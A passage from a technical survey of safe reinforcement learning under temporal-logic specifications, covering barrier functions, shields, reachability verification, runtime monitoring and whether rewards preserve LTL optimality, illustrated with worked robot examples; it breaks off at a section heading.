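A control barrier function does a similar job for continuous states without a finite abstraction. It is a function b that is positive inside the safe set and zero on its boundary. Das, Choudhury and Jagtap (2025), in *Control Barrier Functions for the Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Tasks*, use systems of the form ẋ = f(t, x) + g(t, x)u, where u is the action. An action is permitted if

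∂b/∂x · (f + gu) + ∂b/∂t ≥ −α(b),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The left side is the rate at which b changes, so the condition limits how fast the system may approach the boundary, and at the boundary b may not fall at all.

If the robot on a line sets its velocity directly, then ẋ = u. For the requirement x ≤ 6, take b = 6 − x and α(b) = b. The condition becomes −u ≥ −(6 − x), or

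u ≤ 6 − x.

If the policy outputs a speed of 2 at x = 5.5, the filter reduces it to 0.5. At x = 1 the limit is 5, so a speed of 2 passes unchanged. A robot that starts at 5.5 and always moves right at the highest permitted speed is 0.5e^(−t) short of the boundary after t seconds, so it never crosses. The matching rule on the left is u ≥ −(6 + x).

The filter needs only these two inequalities, however large the neural network is. But the calculation assumes that the robot adopts the new velocity at once and that the filter updates continuously. If the filter updated only every two seconds, a speed of 0.5 would take the robot from 5.5 to 6.5 before the next update. A robot with momentum also can't slow from 2 to 0.5 instantly, so its barrier function would have to include speed as well as position.

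### From "always" to "eventually"

A robot that stands still at x = 0 satisfies both barrier inequalities forever, and a shield for G ¬h never intervenes. The robot is safe but fails the task because it never reaches either side.

A shield can at least keep the goal attainable by blocking actions that lead to dead ends. The shields in *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) permit exactly the moves after which the system can still satisfy the whole formula, including goals it must keep reaching. However, the robot on the line can still satisfy the formula from every position between −6 and 6, so this rule alone also lets it stand still. According to *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025), a shield can't force an agent to visit its goal, but the agent will get there eventually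 under mild assumptions. For example, in a finite environment without dead ends, the agent will reach its goal if the policy keeps trying every permitted action with some minimum probability.

Any single delay is harmless, but delaying forever violates the formula. A shield whose permitted actions depend only on the current state must either always forbid waiting at x = 0 or always permit it. *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) avoids this choice with a shield that raises the policy's probabilities for actions that make the progress the formula still requires. On the way out, it would make a step to the right more likely. The user can adjust the size of this increase during the run, for instance when a robot's battery is low and it has to reach its charger soon.

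The method covers every property that an automaton on infinite trajectories can express, including all of LTL. Using it requires knowing which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities. Anand and colleagues also prove that a weak enough push keeps the expected reward as close as desired to that of the best unshielded policy, provided the agent can get from any state in the winning region to any other. They tested the shield on a simulated robot in a grid, where users could add walls and goals during a run. The guarantee of eventual success has no deadline, and a weak push may take a long time to have an effect.

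Das and colleagues handle deadlines with a spatiotemporal tube, the moving region that keeps any trajectory inside it consistent with an STL formula. For a tube with centre c(t) and radius r(t), their barrier function is

b(t, x) = 1 − ‖x − c(t)‖² / r(t)².

Because the tube moves, the robot must move with it to stay inside. For the robot on a line, the tube has radius 1 and its centre moves from 0 to 4.5 in the first two seconds. If the centre moves at a steady speed, a robot that stays at x = 0 will be outside the tube after about 0.44 seconds. At the tube's left edge, the condition reduces to u ≥ 2.25, so the filter makes the robot keep up with the tube.

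To construct the tube, Das and colleagues check robustness at sampled points inside it. They require a safety margin equal to the distance between samples times a bound on how quickly robustness can change. If the lowest sampled robustness is 0.5 and the bound is 10, every point must lie within 0.05 of a sample. On four benchmark formulas, their method took 0.35 to 0.50 seconds, compared with 6.9 to 85 seconds for a standard mixed-integer optimizer. An earlier barrier method couldn't express two of the four formulas.

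Their largest example is a simulated quadrotor that patrols three regions around a building for 42 seconds and then lands in a goal region by second 50. The method computes the control itself, but any policy that obeys the same inequality has the same guarantee. The method requires known equations of motion and doesn't yet account for motor limits, so if the tube moves faster than the robot can, no available action satisfies the inequality.

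### Computing everything a network could do

Unlike a filter, which changes what the robot does, verification after training leaves the policy unchanged and checks whether any allowed starting state leads to a violation. The most common method computes reachable sets. It starts with a box of initial states, bounds the actions the network could take anywhere in the box, and uses the equations of motion to find a region that contains every possible next state. It then repeats the calculation from that region. If none of the regions touches the hazard, the controller is safe for the period the calculation covers. If a later region fits inside an earlier one, the proof can sometimes extend to all future time.

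The regions are larger than the true reachable sets, so a failed check may be a false alarm. Suppose a policy steers the robot towards 4.5 with velocity u = 4.5 − x, updated every half second, and the robot starts between −0.5 and 0.5. After one step, its actual position is between 2 and 2.5. Bounding x and u separately gives 1.5 to 3, because this combines the highest position with the velocity for the lowest position. After four steps, the computed range is 1.7 to 6.75, which touches the hazard, although the robot never gets past 4.5.

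Better tools keep track of how the action depends on the position, or split the initial box into smaller ones. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares four such tools on 12 benchmarks. The networks have at most 1,000 neurons and five hidden layers. The largest systems have 12 state variables, including a quadrotor that must climb to a set altitude and stay there within a five-second test. Two tools verified the quadrotor. CORA took 33 seconds, while CROWN-Reach split the initial states into 1,024 boxes and took almost an hour. JuliaReach succeeded only when the initial range of each uncertain variable was 100 times smaller.

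Verification can be difficult even with few variables. A spacecraft-docking benchmark has only four, but its speed limit depends nonlinearly on the distance to the other craft, and no tool has verified it for the full set of initial states. Training also affects verification time. CORA took 412 seconds to verify an ordinary navigation network and 2.3 seconds to verify one trained to withstand small input changes.

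Most of these benchmarks require the system to reach a region, avoid one or stay in one. Manganaris and colleagues describe an extension to STL that builds a second network, which maps each initial state to the robustness of the trajectory that follows. Standard tools can then check whether any initial state gives negative robustness.

When verification fails, retraining may fix one problem and create another. Kresse and colleagues propose ReachECO, which instead repairs controllers that divide the state space into finitely many cells and take one fixed action in each. Blocking the last action before a violation may be too late. In the earlier example of the robot with momentum, no action can prevent a violation once the robot is at x = 4 with speed 3. ReachECO therefore moves back one step at a time until it finds a cell where a different action permits a safe continuation. It then changes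 the action in that cell and verifies the controller again. It can also return "unknown", because the exact problem is undecidable for sufficiently general systems. In simulation, it repaired unsafe controllers for cruise control, spacecraft docking and a car moving in the plane.

### Certificates for systems with noise

If random noise has no upper limit, every state is reachable with some small probability, and a reachable-set proof can't succeed. A certificate function bounds the probability of a violation instead. Let V be a function of the state that is never negative, is at least 1 everywhere in the hazard, and rises by at most c per step on average. The probability of entering the hazard within N steps is then at most

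V(x₀) + cN.

Suppose a policy halves the robot's position x at every step, and noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.3 then shifts the robot. The function V = x²/36 reaches 1 at the edge of the hazard. Its expected value after a step is (0.25x² + 0.09)/36, which exceeds V(x) by at most 0.0025. A robot that starts at 0 therefore has at most a 5% chance of entering the hazard within 20 steps. The calculation covers every possible trajectory without simulating any. The bound can be very cautious, since with Gaussian noise the true chance here is practically zero.

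For complex systems, researchers often train a second neural network as the certificate. As Manganaris and colleagues explain, the training penalizes violations of the certificate's conditions at sampled states, so the conditions may still fail elsewhere. Some methods use a solver to search for such failures and add them to the training data. Once the solver proves that none remain, the certificate is valid for the model. Most certificates show that a system stays in a region or stabilizes, and these properties are only a small part of what temporal logic can express.

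*Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) uses data to estimate a set of states in which an agent can remain with a required probability. A filter then keeps any learner's actions consistent with that set. The method enlarges the set using one part of the data and certifies it using the rest, so the check doesn't rely on the data used to build the set. It assumes that the transition probabilities are linear in features the designer knows.

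### Predicting robustness with a known error rate

Conformal prediction needs no equations of motion. Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, use it to estimate, partway through a run, whether the run will satisfy an STL formula. A neural network predicts the rest of the trajectory, which gives a predicted robustness. The method then corrects this number for the network's past errors:

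1. Collect k calibration runs that played no part in training the predictor.
2. For each run, subtract the actual robustness from the predicted robustness. A large positive error means the prediction was too optimistic.
3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest. For an error rate δ, let C be the error at position ⌈(k + 1)(1 − δ)⌉, rounding up.
4. In a new run, subtract C from the predicted robustness.

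With 99 calibration runs and a 5% error rate, the position is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so C is the 95th smallest error. The new run's error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 when added to the 99 calibration errors, so it is at most C with a probability of at least 95%. If C is 0.3 and the predicted robustness is 0.5, the lower bound is 0.2, and the monitor can report success at this error rate. If the predicted robustness is 0.2, the lower bound is −0.1, and the monitor can't report success.

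The method works for any predictor, but a poor one produces a large C and few useful answers. Lindemann and colleagues tested the method on an F-16 aircraft and a self-driving car. The size of the policy network doesn't matter, because the method uses only recorded trajectories.

The new run must come from the same distribution as the calibration runs, and all the runs must be independent. Retraining the policy or using a monitor that changes the robot's behaviour can break this assumption. The 95% is also an average over possible calibration sets and new runs. With 99 calibration runs, the true rate for one particular set typically differs from 95% by about two percentage points. A monitor could also reach 95% overall while being wrong on nearly all foggy runs, as long as fog is rare and it is right on nearly all clear-weather runs.

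*Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) relaxes the requirement that the distributions match. It uses a larger correction, which remains valid if the new distribution differs from the old one by no more than a preset limit, which the designer has to justify.

### How good does the model have to be?

Each of these guarantees depends on an abstraction, equations of motion or calibration data that the designer supplies. The main objection is that these are hardest to get right in the complex environments where learning is most useful. Manganaris and colleagues call the assumption of a faithful discrete abstraction "burdensome and unrealistic in most cases". They add that reachable-set methods need highly accurate models and have succeeded mostly in small simulations.

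One benchmark in Sasaki and colleagues' comparison shows that a modelling choice can change the verification result. Three tools assumed that a network controlling a pendulum updates its action every 0.05 seconds, and they verified it. The fourth tool, immrax, assumed continuous updates and found a violation for the same network and pendulum.

Alshiekh and colleagues reply that a shield can be built from a coarse model of the environment, as long as the model is conservative. It can omit anything irrelevant to safety. The computation needed to build the shield then depends on the formula and this small model, not on the full environment. For the water tank, the model only needs limits on the flow.

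This reply is convincing if the designer knows reasonably tight limits. If the inflow could be anything up to 40 litres per second, three seconds could add 120 litres to a 100-litre tank. The shield could never allow the valve to open, but without inflow the tank might run dry. The winning region would then be empty, and the shield would have no safe action to choose.

Where such limits are unknown, a system can learn its model and account for the uncertainty. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) learns the equations of motion and estimates their error. Its shield accepts the policy's action only if a backup controller could then, with high probability, return the system to a known safe region within a fixed number of steps. The designer still has to supply the backup controller and the safe region, and running this check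 at every step takes up most of the training time. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps updating the shield as new data arrive. However, to learn about actions the shield currently blocks, the agent has to try some of them, so collecting better data reduces safety somewhat.

Probabilistic shields are also harder to combine. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) shows that merging two safe shields can produce an unsafe one. Suppose the total risk may not exceed 10%, and a route has two shortcuts that each carry an 8% risk. Two shields that each permit a different shortcut are both safe, but merging them permits both shortcuts and allows a total risk of about 15%. The designer has to check safety after every addition, and the final shield depends on their order.

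One advantage of an explicit model is that the system can detect some of the model's errors during operation. If the water rises by 3 litres in one second, the assumed limit of 2 litres per second is wrong, and the controller can close the valve and raise an alarm. A larger error may leave no time to respond. For example, if the tank holds 93 litres, an inflow of 8 litres per second could overflow it before the next reading.

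## Does the policy with the highest reward satisfy the formula most often?

Shields and proofs need a model of the environment. Without one, the designer has to rely on the reward, so the policy with the highest reward should also be the one most likely to satisfy the formula. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) calls a translation from formulas to rewards optimality-preserving if, for any transition probabilities, every policy that maximizes the reward also maximizes the probability of satisfying the formula. The translation may depend on the formula, states, actions and labels, but not on the transition probabilities, because the learner doesn't know them.

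With ordinary discounting, the policy with the highest reward can fail to be the one that satisfies the formula most often, even on the robot's task. In the unit-step world, the robot needs nine steps to visit 3 and then −3. With a reward of 1 on completion and γ = 0.9, it earns 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43. Suppose the robot can also sprint, covering three units per step, but breaks down before finishing on 40% of sprints. Sprinting takes three steps and earns 0.6 × 0.9² ≈ 0.49 on average. The policy with the highest reward therefore sprints and completes the task 60% of the time, although walking always succeeds. Raising γ to 0.99 fixes this, because walking then earns 0.92 and sprinting 0.59. On tasks without an end, raising γ can have the opposite effect.

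### Discounting only the accepting steps

Voloshin and colleagues give an example in which an agent has to visit an accepting state infinitely often and chooses once between two actions. Action A leads to a loop that visits an accepting state every second step. Action B leads with probability α to a loop that visits one at every step, and otherwise to a dead end. If each visit pays 1, the returns are

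A: 1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … = 1/(1 − γ²)

B: α(1 + γ + γ² + …) = α/(1 − γ).

With α = 0.9 and γ = 0.99, A earns about 50 and B earns 90, so the learner chooses B and fails one time in ten on a task it could always complete. Because 1 − γ² = (1 − γ)(1 + γ), B earns more whenever

α > 1/(1 + γ).

This threshold is 0.67 at γ = 0.5 and 0.503 at γ = 0.99, so riskier versions of B can earn more than A when γ is closer to 1. With α = 0.9, A earns more only if γ is below 1/9, and a learner with a γ that low would ignore almost everything beyond the next step or two.

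Voloshin and colleagues address this with eventual discounting, which multiplies later rewards by γ only after a step in an accepting state. The time between visits does not reduce the reward, so the first visit is worth 1, the second γ and the third γ², however far apart they are. A then earns 1/(1 − γ) = 100 and B earns 0.9 × 100 = 90, so A correctly ranks above B.

The correction is not exact in general. A trajectory that satisfies the formula makes infinitely many accepting visits and earns 1/(1 − γ). A trajectory that makes n visits and then fails earns (1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ). If V is a policy's expected return, then

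(1 − γ)V = P(satisfy) + P(fail) × E[1 − γⁿ | fail].

The last term is the error, and it is small if failing trajectories make few accepting visits. Since 1 − γⁿ is at most n log(1/γ), Voloshin and colleagues can prove that the policy with the highest return has a satisfaction probability within

2m log(1/γ)

of the best possible. Here m is the largest average number of accepting visits that any policy makes on its failing trajectories. With γ = 0.99 and m = 10, the gap is at most 0.20. Once m reaches 50, the bound exceeds 1 and is empty, because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1.

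The error can change which policy the learner chooses. Suppose the only alternative to B is an action C that makes 1,000 accepting visits and then always fails. At γ = 0.99, C earns 99.996 and B earns 90, so the learner chooses C, which never satisfies the formula. At γ = 0.9999, C earns about 950 and B earns 9,000, so the learner chooses B. To choose γ, the designer would have to know how long a policy can keep making accepting visits before it fails.

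In a finite MDP, m is finite because it is enough to compare deterministic policies on the product, and there are only finitely many of them. But a neural policy's weights vary continuously. If they can make the chance of an error on each lap arbitrarily small but never zero, some policies complete arbitrarily many laps before they fail, so m is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee for any γ. Voloshin and colleagues reply that computers have finite precision, so there are only finitely many policies. This makes m finite, but it may be so large that the bound is useless for any practical γ.

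### Two discount factors

A slightly older method, which Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues published in 2020, also discounts the time between visits, but much less than the visits themselves. For a small number r, an accepting state pays r and multiplies later rewards by 1 − r. Every other state pays nothing and multiplies later rewards by 1 − r². A loop that stays in accepting states earns r + (1 − r)r + (1 − r)²r + … = 1, so returns are on the same scale as probabilities. A loop that visits an accepting state every k steps earns

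r / (1 − (1 − r)(1 − r²)^(k−1)).

As r shrinks, the loss from waiting, r², shrinks much faster than the reward, r, so this return approaches 1 for any fixed k. The table shows the method applied to action A, first with a visit every second step and then every 101st step. Action B earns 0.900 in every row. The last column gives the number of steps after which the rest of a trajectory can change its return by at most 0.01.

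| r | A, every 2nd step | A, every 101st step | Steps that matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.917 | 0.149 | 460 |
| 0.01 | 0.990 | 0.504 | 46,000 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.909 | 4.6 million |

The slow version of A beats B only in the last row, where the learner must account for millions of steps. Alur and colleagues explain that the method preserves optimality once its discount factors are close enough to 1, but how close they must be depends on the unknown transition probabilities. The same is true of the reward that Hahn and colleagues designed for LDBAs.

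Shao and Kwiatkowska (2023), in *Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees*, object that earlier papers usually prove only that suitable parameters exist, or give needlessly strict bounds for them. They derive better bounds for their own reward, which also counts accepting visits. To evaluate the learned policy, they give it and the true model to PRISM, a model checker that computes the satisfaction probability directly, instead of relying on the reward. This works for research benchmarks, where the experimenter knows the transition probabilities.

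The choice of parameters matters in practice. In *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, Shao (2025) varied the discount factor on a small task with a gate that opens at random. The algorithm converged to the optimal policy at 0.99 and 0.995 but not at 0.9.

### Why no discounted reward works everywhere

Alur and colleagues prove that no optimality-preserving translation to discounted reward machines exists, even for "eventually reach the goal". Their proof uses an agent that chooses once between two actions:

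- The direct action leads to the goal with probability p and otherwise to a dead end.
- The waiting action leads to a waiting room, which the agent leaves for the goal with probability q at each step.

If p = 1 and q = 0, the direct action always succeeds and the waiting action never does, so any suitable reward must give the direct action a higher return by some margin. Now let p be slightly below 1 and q slightly above 0. Waiting is now the better choice, because the agent eventually leaves the room and reaches the goal with probability 1. But if q is small enough, the agent almost certainly spends the first few thousand steps in the waiting room, as it did when q was 0. Because of discounting, later rewards add almost nothing to the return, so the direct action still has the higher return.

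With a reward of 1 at the goal, γ = 0.99, p = 0.99 and q = 0.0001, the direct action earns 0.99 and the waiting action about 0.01. A large enough γ would make waiting earn more, but a smaller q would reverse this again. The proof doesn't limit the reward machine's memory, so it also covers rewards that depend on the whole history. A similar argument covers safety.

The theorem keeps the environment fixed. Alur and colleagues also consider translations that modify it, for example by adding an automaton's state or a new sink, as long as a simulator of the original can run the modified version. They ask for a stronger property, that a policy nearly optimal for the reward is also nearly optimal for the formula. This matters because training rarely finds the exact optimum. They prove that no such translation to discounted rewards exists for safety if each step of the modified environment uses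 at most one step of the original.

A tiny change in the environment can greatly change the probability of satisfying the formula while barely changing the expected return. Suppose a robot stays in a safe room but has a one-in-a-million chance of leaving it at each step. Its probability of staying safe forever is 0, but it would be 1 if the robot had no chance of leaving. If each safe step gives a reward of 1 and γ = 0.99, the expected return in the two cases differs by about 0.01%.

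### Two environments that look the same

Yang and colleagues show that learning directly from the formula, without a reward, doesn't remove the difficulty. They study probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantees. Under such a guarantee, after N samples, the learned policy's satisfaction probability is within ε of the best possible, with probability at least 1 − δ. N may depend on ε, δ, the formula and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities. Yang and colleagues prove that an LTL formula has such a guarantee if and only if a fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether it is satisfied.

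Their argument uses two environments in which the agent starts in state g, has two actions, and must satisfy the formula F h, "eventually reach h". In the first environment, action 1 leads to h with probability p, action 2 leads to a dead end with probability p, and the agent otherwise stays in g. The second environment swaps the two actions. In either environment, an agent that always takes the action that can reach h satisfies the formula with probability 1, and an agent that always takes the other action never satisfies it.

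Suppose p = 0.001 and the agent tries actions 100 times. The chance that it leaves g at least once is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10%. If it never leaves, its data are equally likely in both environments and it can only guess. Overall it picks the right action about 55% of the time. To be right with probability 1 − δ in both environments, it needs

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

samples. For δ = 0.1 this is 16 samples if p = 0.1, 1,609 if p = 0.001 and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. The agent doesn't know p, so no N chosen in advance is enough.

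The argument extends to every formula that cannot always be decided within a fixed number of steps. Each such formula has a pattern of labels that can repeat any number of times while leaving open whether the formula will be satisfied. Yang and colleagues attach this pattern to g. To h and the dead end they attach two continuations, one that satisfies the formula and one that violates it. For the robot, the pattern can be the empty label it produces while waiting at x = 0. However long it has waited, it may still go on to satisfy F(a ∧ F b) ∧ G ¬h, or it may never move and so violate it. In a finite world, the theorem does not cover the STL version with deadlines, because that formula is always decided within five seconds.

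Yang and colleagues also ran existing algorithms on the pair of environments, with p between 0.1 and 0.001 and up to 100,000 samples. For every p, the chance of learning a policy within 0.1 of the best rose towards 1 with more samples, but smaller values of p required more of them. An experimenter who doesn't know p therefore can't tell how likely a given run is to have learned such a policy.

Discounted rewards avoid the problem because distant events hardly affect them. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023), in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, call an objective uniformly continuous if, for every ε, there is a horizon H such that any two trajectories with the same first H steps have scores within ε of each other. For rewards between 0 and 1 discounted at γ = 0.9, H = 66 is enough for ε = 0.01. The formula F h has no such horizon, because two trajectories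 can both stay in g for a million steps and still score 0 and 1.

Every uniformly continuous objective provably has a PAC guarantee. This includes discounted reward machines and, for fixed parameters, the method with two discount factors. The guarantee for that method applies to its return, which matches the formula only if r is small enough. With r = 0.01, a learner could reliably find the policy with the highest return and still choose B over the slow version of A. For F h, the return under eventual discounting is the satisfaction probability times 1/(1 − γ), so it ranks policies correctly but is just as hard to learn as the formula.

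### Rewarding the long-run average

The average reward per step over an infinite run gives early and late steps equal weight. Averaging alone doesn't fix the problem in the example with A and B, since a reward of 1 per accepting visit gives A an average of 0.5 and B an average of 0.9. Alur and colleagues show that any reward machine that reads only labels has this problem with recurrence formulas, because it can't reward rare visits that continue forever as much as frequent ones.

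In *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, Le and colleagues (2024) solve the problem with a reward machine that also reads the environment's states and the agent's actions. Their example is a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. At home the car can stay or drive to the station, and from the station it can only drive home. A car that visits once and then stays home forever satisfies the formula, while one that never leaves home violates it. If the reward depends only on states and actions, both cars get the same long-run average, equal to the reward for staying home, because a single trip doesn't change the average over an infinite run.

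A reward machine with three states can distinguish them by recording whether the car has made no visits, one visit, or more than one. It gives a reward of 1 per step while the count is one and 0 otherwise. A car that makes exactly one visit has an average reward of 1, even if it waits a thousand steps first. A car that never visits, or visits twice, has an average reward of 0.

For general formulas, the machine has to detect when the agent has settled into satisfying behaviour. In a finite MDP, almost every run ends in an end component, a set of product states and actions within which the agent can stay forever and reach any state from any other. The run satisfies the formula if the part of the product it visits infinitely often meets the automaton's acceptance condition.

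If every step in an end component that contains an accepting state gets a reward of 1, a policy can get the maximum reward and still violate the formula. Suppose the formula requires the agent to visit an office infinitely often, and the agent can either walk between the office and the corridor or stand still in the corridor. All of these actions belong to one end component, so the agent would get a reward of 1 at every step even if it stood still in the corridor forever.

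Le and colleagues therefore pick one action for each state so that an agent following these actions keeps returning to the accepting state. The machine gives a reward of 1 per step while the agent follows them and stops if it deviates. In the earlier example, A now receives 1 at every step of its loop, including the steps between accepting visits, and B receives 0.9 on average.

To find these components, the machine needs a list of the possible transitions but not their probabilities. If the list isn't available, the machine builds it by recording each transition that occurs, and recalculates the components whenever it adds one. A new transition also cancels the penalty for an earlier deviation. Le and colleagues prove that this translation preserves optimality for all of LTL, and that a policy within ε of the best average reward is also within ε of the best satisfaction probability. This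 answers a question Alur and colleagues had left open.

The machine can have an enormous number of states. In the robot's unit-step world, 31 combinations of position and automaton state can occur, with about 60 transitions between them. A record of which transitions the robot has seen could in principle take 2⁶⁰ values, or about 10¹⁸. If the designer knows in advance which transitions are possible, the machine needs only about as many states as the automaton.

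Like LTL, average reward is hard to learn because a tiny probability can determine what happens in the long run. Le and colleagues' algorithm solves a sequence of discounted problems instead. In round k it uses a discount factor of 1 − 1/k, an error tolerance of 1/k and a failure probability of 1/k². The failure probabilities add up to a finite number, so with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail. From some round onwards, every policy the algorithm returns is optimal for the average reward and therefore for the formula, but the algorithm can't detect when it has reached that round.

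### When does the learner become optimal?

*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) uses no rewards and relates the turning point to properties of the environment. Its algorithm handles tasks of the form "eventually reach the goal". In a finite MDP, maximizing the probability of satisfying any LTL formula reduces to a task of this form, where the goal is the set of product states from which the agent can satisfy the formula with certainty.

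The algorithm starts from the fact that PAC guarantees for reachability do exist if the learner knows the smallest non-zero transition probability, p_min. Since it doesn't know p_min, it guesses. In stage k it assumes that p_min is at least 1/2ᵏ, and it also sets its error tolerance and its failure probability to 1/2ᵏ. It then simulates the environment, builds a partial model and computes the best policy for that model. The proof has three steps:

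1. The guess eventually falls below the true p_min. If p_min is 0.001, this happens at stage 10. From then on, each stage has a valid PAC guarantee.
2. A finite MDP has finitely many deterministic memoryless policies, so there is a gap between the best satisfaction probability and the next best. Once the error tolerance is smaller than this gap, a nearly optimal policy has to be optimal.
3. The failure probabilities add up to a finite number, so only finitely many stages fail.

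Palasamudram and colleagues say their result is stronger than that of Le and colleagues, which they describe as convergence in value only. However, Le and colleagues' theorem also states that the policies are exactly optimal from some round onwards. Palasamudram and colleagues improve on it by expressing the turning point in terms of p_min and the gap between policies, and by providing an implementation.

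The worst-case turning point can't be reached in practice. For an environment with four states, two actions and probabilities in multiples of 0.1, the proven lower limit on the gap is about 6 × 10⁻²⁴. The tolerance doesn't get that small until stage 78, which would need more than 10²⁴ rounds of updates to the estimated values.

In practice the algorithm was much faster. Across nine standard benchmarks, the learned policy's success rate settled at stage 2 in the median case. On one of them, a model of philosophers who share forks, the algorithm found a good policy long before it could show that the policy was good, because its upper and lower bounds on the best success rate began to converge only around stage 16. The benchmarks don't all test this equally well. In at least one, Zeroconf, the best possible success rate is 0, so every policy is optimal.

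### Guarantees from known properties of the environment

If the designer knows a lower limit on p_min, the two environments of Yang and colleagues are no longer a problem. With p known to be at least 0.001, 1,609 samples give a 90% chance of choosing the right action. The limit also helps a learner decide whether it is trapped in a loop. Any action that could take it out would do so with a probability of at least 0.001, so after about 4,600 tries without leaving, the chance of having missed such an exit is below 1%.

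Other properties can replace p_min. Fu and Topcu's early algorithm has a PAC guarantee that depends on how long the environment takes to settle into its long-run behaviour. Palasamudram and colleagues list later results that use related measures of time or distance.

These assumptions are reasonable for a board game or a simulator whose designer specified the random events. They are harder to justify for a physical robot, where the rarest relevant event may be a failure that nobody has seen. Yang and colleagues also describe a more modest option, in which the algorithm returns a policy and the best error bound it can prove within a time budget. That bound is always valid, but it may be 1, which gives no information about the policy.

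### Discounting the logic itself

Another reply is to change what the formula means. Alur, Bastani and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL*, study a version of LTL in which each temporal operator has a discount factor λ below 1 and each trajectory gets a value between 0 and 1:

- F_λ p has the value λⁿ if p first becomes true at step n, and 0 if it never does.
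- G_λ p has the value 1 − λⁿ if p first becomes false at step n, and 1 if it never does.
- A conjunction has the smaller of its two values, and ¬φ has 1 minus the value of φ.

Distant events have little effect on these values, so PAC guarantees exist. If the robot in the safe room has a one-in-a-million chance of falling out at each step, G_λ safe has an expected value of about 0.9999 with λ = 0.99, compared with 1 for a robot that never falls out. A learner that can't tell these two cases apart therefore loses at most about 0.0001 in expected value.

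However, the best policy for discounted LTL may not be the one that satisfies the original formula most often. With λ = 0.9, a robot that walks to 3 and then to −3 gets a value of 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39. A sprint that takes three steps and succeeds 60% of the time gets 0.6 × 0.9³ ≈ 0.44, so the robot sprints, as it did under ordinary discounting. This is appropriate if the designer would accept a 40% risk of failure in order to finish sooner, but the LTL formula doesn't include that preference.

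Contradictory formulas can also have high values. No trajectory satisfies G p ∧ F ¬p (p always holds and eventually fails). In discounted LTL with λ = 0.99, a trajectory on which p holds for 69 steps and then fails gets a value of about 0.5, because both parts are half satisfied. The best policy has to count these steps, so it needs more memory as λ approaches 1. If the operators in a formula have different discount factors, the best policy may need infinite memory. If they all share one discount factor, Alur and colleagues can translate the formula into an ordinary reward machine with discounted rewards.

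### What finite training episodes can show

Training episodes are finite, so they can't prove or refute a recurrence formula such as GF p unless the learner knows more about the environment. Interpreting the formula over a finite episode doesn't solve this, because GF p and FG p then both mean that p holds at the last step, as Alur and colleagues point out. A robot that keeps passing through a room and a robot that settles there get the same verdict if both end in the room.

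Cutting episodes short can also undo the benefit of eventual discounting. In the example with A and B, suppose γ = 0.99 and each episode lasts 200 steps. A makes 100 accepting visits and earns about 63. B makes 200 visits when it succeeds and earns about 78 on average, so the learner again chooses B. A earns more only if episodes last longer than about 440 steps. If A were slower, episodes would have to be even longer, and the designer doesn't know in advance how slow the safe option is.

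A good safety record is also limited evidence about infinite behaviour. If a policy completes 1,000 independent episodes of 100 steps without entering the hazard, the designer can conclude with 95% confidence that the chance of entering it within 100 steps is below 0.3%. But a policy with a one-in-a-million chance of entering the hazard at each step has a 90% chance of passing the same test, and it violates G ¬h with probability 1 if it runs forever. Voloshin and colleagues suggest requiring good behaviour for a long but finite time instead. For a robot that will operate for 10,000 hours, such a formula may match the designer's goal better than "always" does, and it has a PAC guarantee in a finite environment.

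### Continuous states and actions

The guarantees in this section are for finite MDPs, and their proofs depend on the MDP being finite. With continuous actions there are infinitely many policies, so the gap between the best policy and the next best can be zero, and then no error tolerance is small enough to single out the best. When a robot's next position has a continuous distribution, each exact position has probability 0, so there is no smallest non-zero transition probability to guess. The reward machine of Le and colleagues also can't record every transition, because the robot may never make the same one twice.

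The impossibility results, by contrast, still apply, because a continuous environment can contain two regions and a dead end that behave just like the two environments of Yang and colleagues. A guarantee for all continuous environments would therefore have to cover these cases too.

Shao calls optimality guarantees for LTL with continuous states and actions an open problem, and suggests that dividing the state space into finitely many cells might help. Gradient-based training may also stop at a neural policy that doesn't have the highest reward, even when the reward matches the formula exactly.

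## Satisfying a formula strongly or satisfying it often

Up to this point, the best policy has been the one with the highest satisfaction probability. A learner that uses robustness as its reward has a different aim, the highest expected robustness, and this can favour a different policy. Take the robot on a line with its deadlines, and compare two policies:

- The cautious policy always turns round at 3.1 and −3.1, so its robustness is always 0.1.
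- The bold policy aims for 4.5 and −4.5. In 60% of runs it succeeds, with a robustness of 1.5, the highest possible. In the other 40% the robot slips and gets only as far right as 2.5, which gives a robustness of −0.5.

The bold policy has an expected robustness of 0.6 × 1.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.7, seven times that of the cautious policy. Yet it satisfies the formula only 60% of the time, while the cautious policy always does. In general, if a policy satisfies the formula with probability p, then

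expected robustness = p × (average margin of successful runs) − (1 − p) × (average shortfall of failed runs).

A policy can raise this number by succeeding more often, but also by succeeding more comfortably or failing less badly.

### Two problems from 2015

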